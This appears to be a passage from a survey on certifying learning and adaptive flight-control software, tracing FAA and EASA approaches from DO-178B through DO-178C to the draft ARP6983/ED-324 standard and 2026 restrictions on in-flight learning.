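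A person can more easily check what a system has learned if the result is readable. From 506 examples of housing in Boston, one learner produced a decision tree too complicated to read. Another produced a single rule, selecting homes with a certain number of rooms in areas with a low ratio of pupils to teachers. Of the homes it selected, 97% were in the most expensive group, compared with 29% of all the homes. But the rule covered only 38 of the 506. The 97% also appears to come from the same examples that produced the rule, which would fail the survey's own test of external validity.

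### The search for a route to approval

By 2008 the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controllers for US civil airspace except those using gain scheduling. In this method, engineers choose controller settings for many flight conditions in advance, and the computer selects the right ones in flight. This lets engineers test every setting, although they cannot list every way an aircraft might be damaged.

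DO-178B had no criteria for deciding whether a test plan was good enough, so the FAA and the engineers working with it had to use their own judgment. This was harder because they had no earlier approval to compare a new plan with. Jacklin also doubted that a Lyapunov proof would persuade officials if only specialists in control theory could understand it.

Learning controllers also complicated the use of backup systems. DO-178B preferred two systems that did the same calculation by different methods, so a disagreement would reveal a fault. But two learning controllers can disagree for a while even when both work properly, because they may reach the same result in different ways.

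According to Jacklin, developers could either promise less, so that the requirements became specific enough to test, or add monitors to check the controller in flight. Letting the pilot decide whether to switch the controller on might also allow certification at a less demanding level. For example, an autopilot for small Cirrus aircraft that could level the wings from a 75-degree bank at the press of a button had been certified as an aid to the pilot, although it did not learn.

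Another possibility was a safety case, a document in which developers list the hazards and argue that they have controlled each one. Europe's nuclear industry already used safety cases. Jacklin questioned whether showing that developers had followed the best available practice proved the system safe, but acknowledged that software that met DO-178B could also be unsafe.

RTCA replaced DO-178B with DO-178C in December 2011 and added supplements, including one on formal methods. Wilkinson and colleagues studied whether the new standard could work for adaptive software. They noted that adaptive control was already used in production guided bombs but not in commercial aircraft.

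They concluded that testing alone could not provide enough assurance. Each learned parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a fixed range. Testers also may not know what output to expect, because the correct output depends on what the system has learned by then.

The proposed solution began with the aircraft as a whole. Engineers would first define safety properties for the adaptive system, such as keeping its parameters within ranges that guarantee stability. They would then design the system to have these properties and use formal methods to verify that the software preserved them. Monitors would detect any violation in flight and switch to a fallback. The supplements to DO-178C made this more practical because they allowed analysis to replace some testing.

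Wilkinson and colleagues thought this would not require major changes to the rules, but they listed two techniques that did not yet exist. One would divide the possible learned states into a manageable number of groups, so that one tested state could represent its group. The other would measure how many of the learned states the tests had covered. Without these techniques, developers could follow the proposed process and still not know when they had tested enough.

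### The rules in 2026

Regulators have since made progress mainly by separating systems that have finished learning from those that are still learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the FAA, in its 2024 roadmap, calls the first kind "learned" and the second "learning", and restricts initial approvals to models that do not change in use. This restriction largely avoids the argument about determinism.

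The FAA starts with simple projects and develops rules from them. One was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude. It is at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety. The pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The company documented the network's design, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could show that the network met the regulations.

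The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance instead. It asks developers to test a model on independent data and to calculate a bound on how much worse it might perform on new data. It also asks for explanations that engineers and users can understand. In effect, EASA now expects two of the survey's criteria, external validity and readability. It said it would initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B.

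In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The rules cover AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. 120magl's blog post *Christmas Challenge* lists online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the rules' exclusions.

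SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who developed the error bounds for neural fuel gauges, is secretary of the EUROCAE group. The first version covers only supervised learning done before use, up to level C. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the ban on online learning as a way to limit risk. The first ballot received about 1,800 comments. The two bodies had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but the EUROCAE group's web page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

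A learning flight controller like the F-15's would therefore fail to qualify, both because it learns in service and because losing control of an airliner would be catastrophic. An airline that wanted its software to learn from experience would have to collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and get the new version approved.

EUROCAE plans to report by June 2027 on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A standard that covered it might still not allow learning in flight, because developers can train such a system in a simulator and fix its weights before use.
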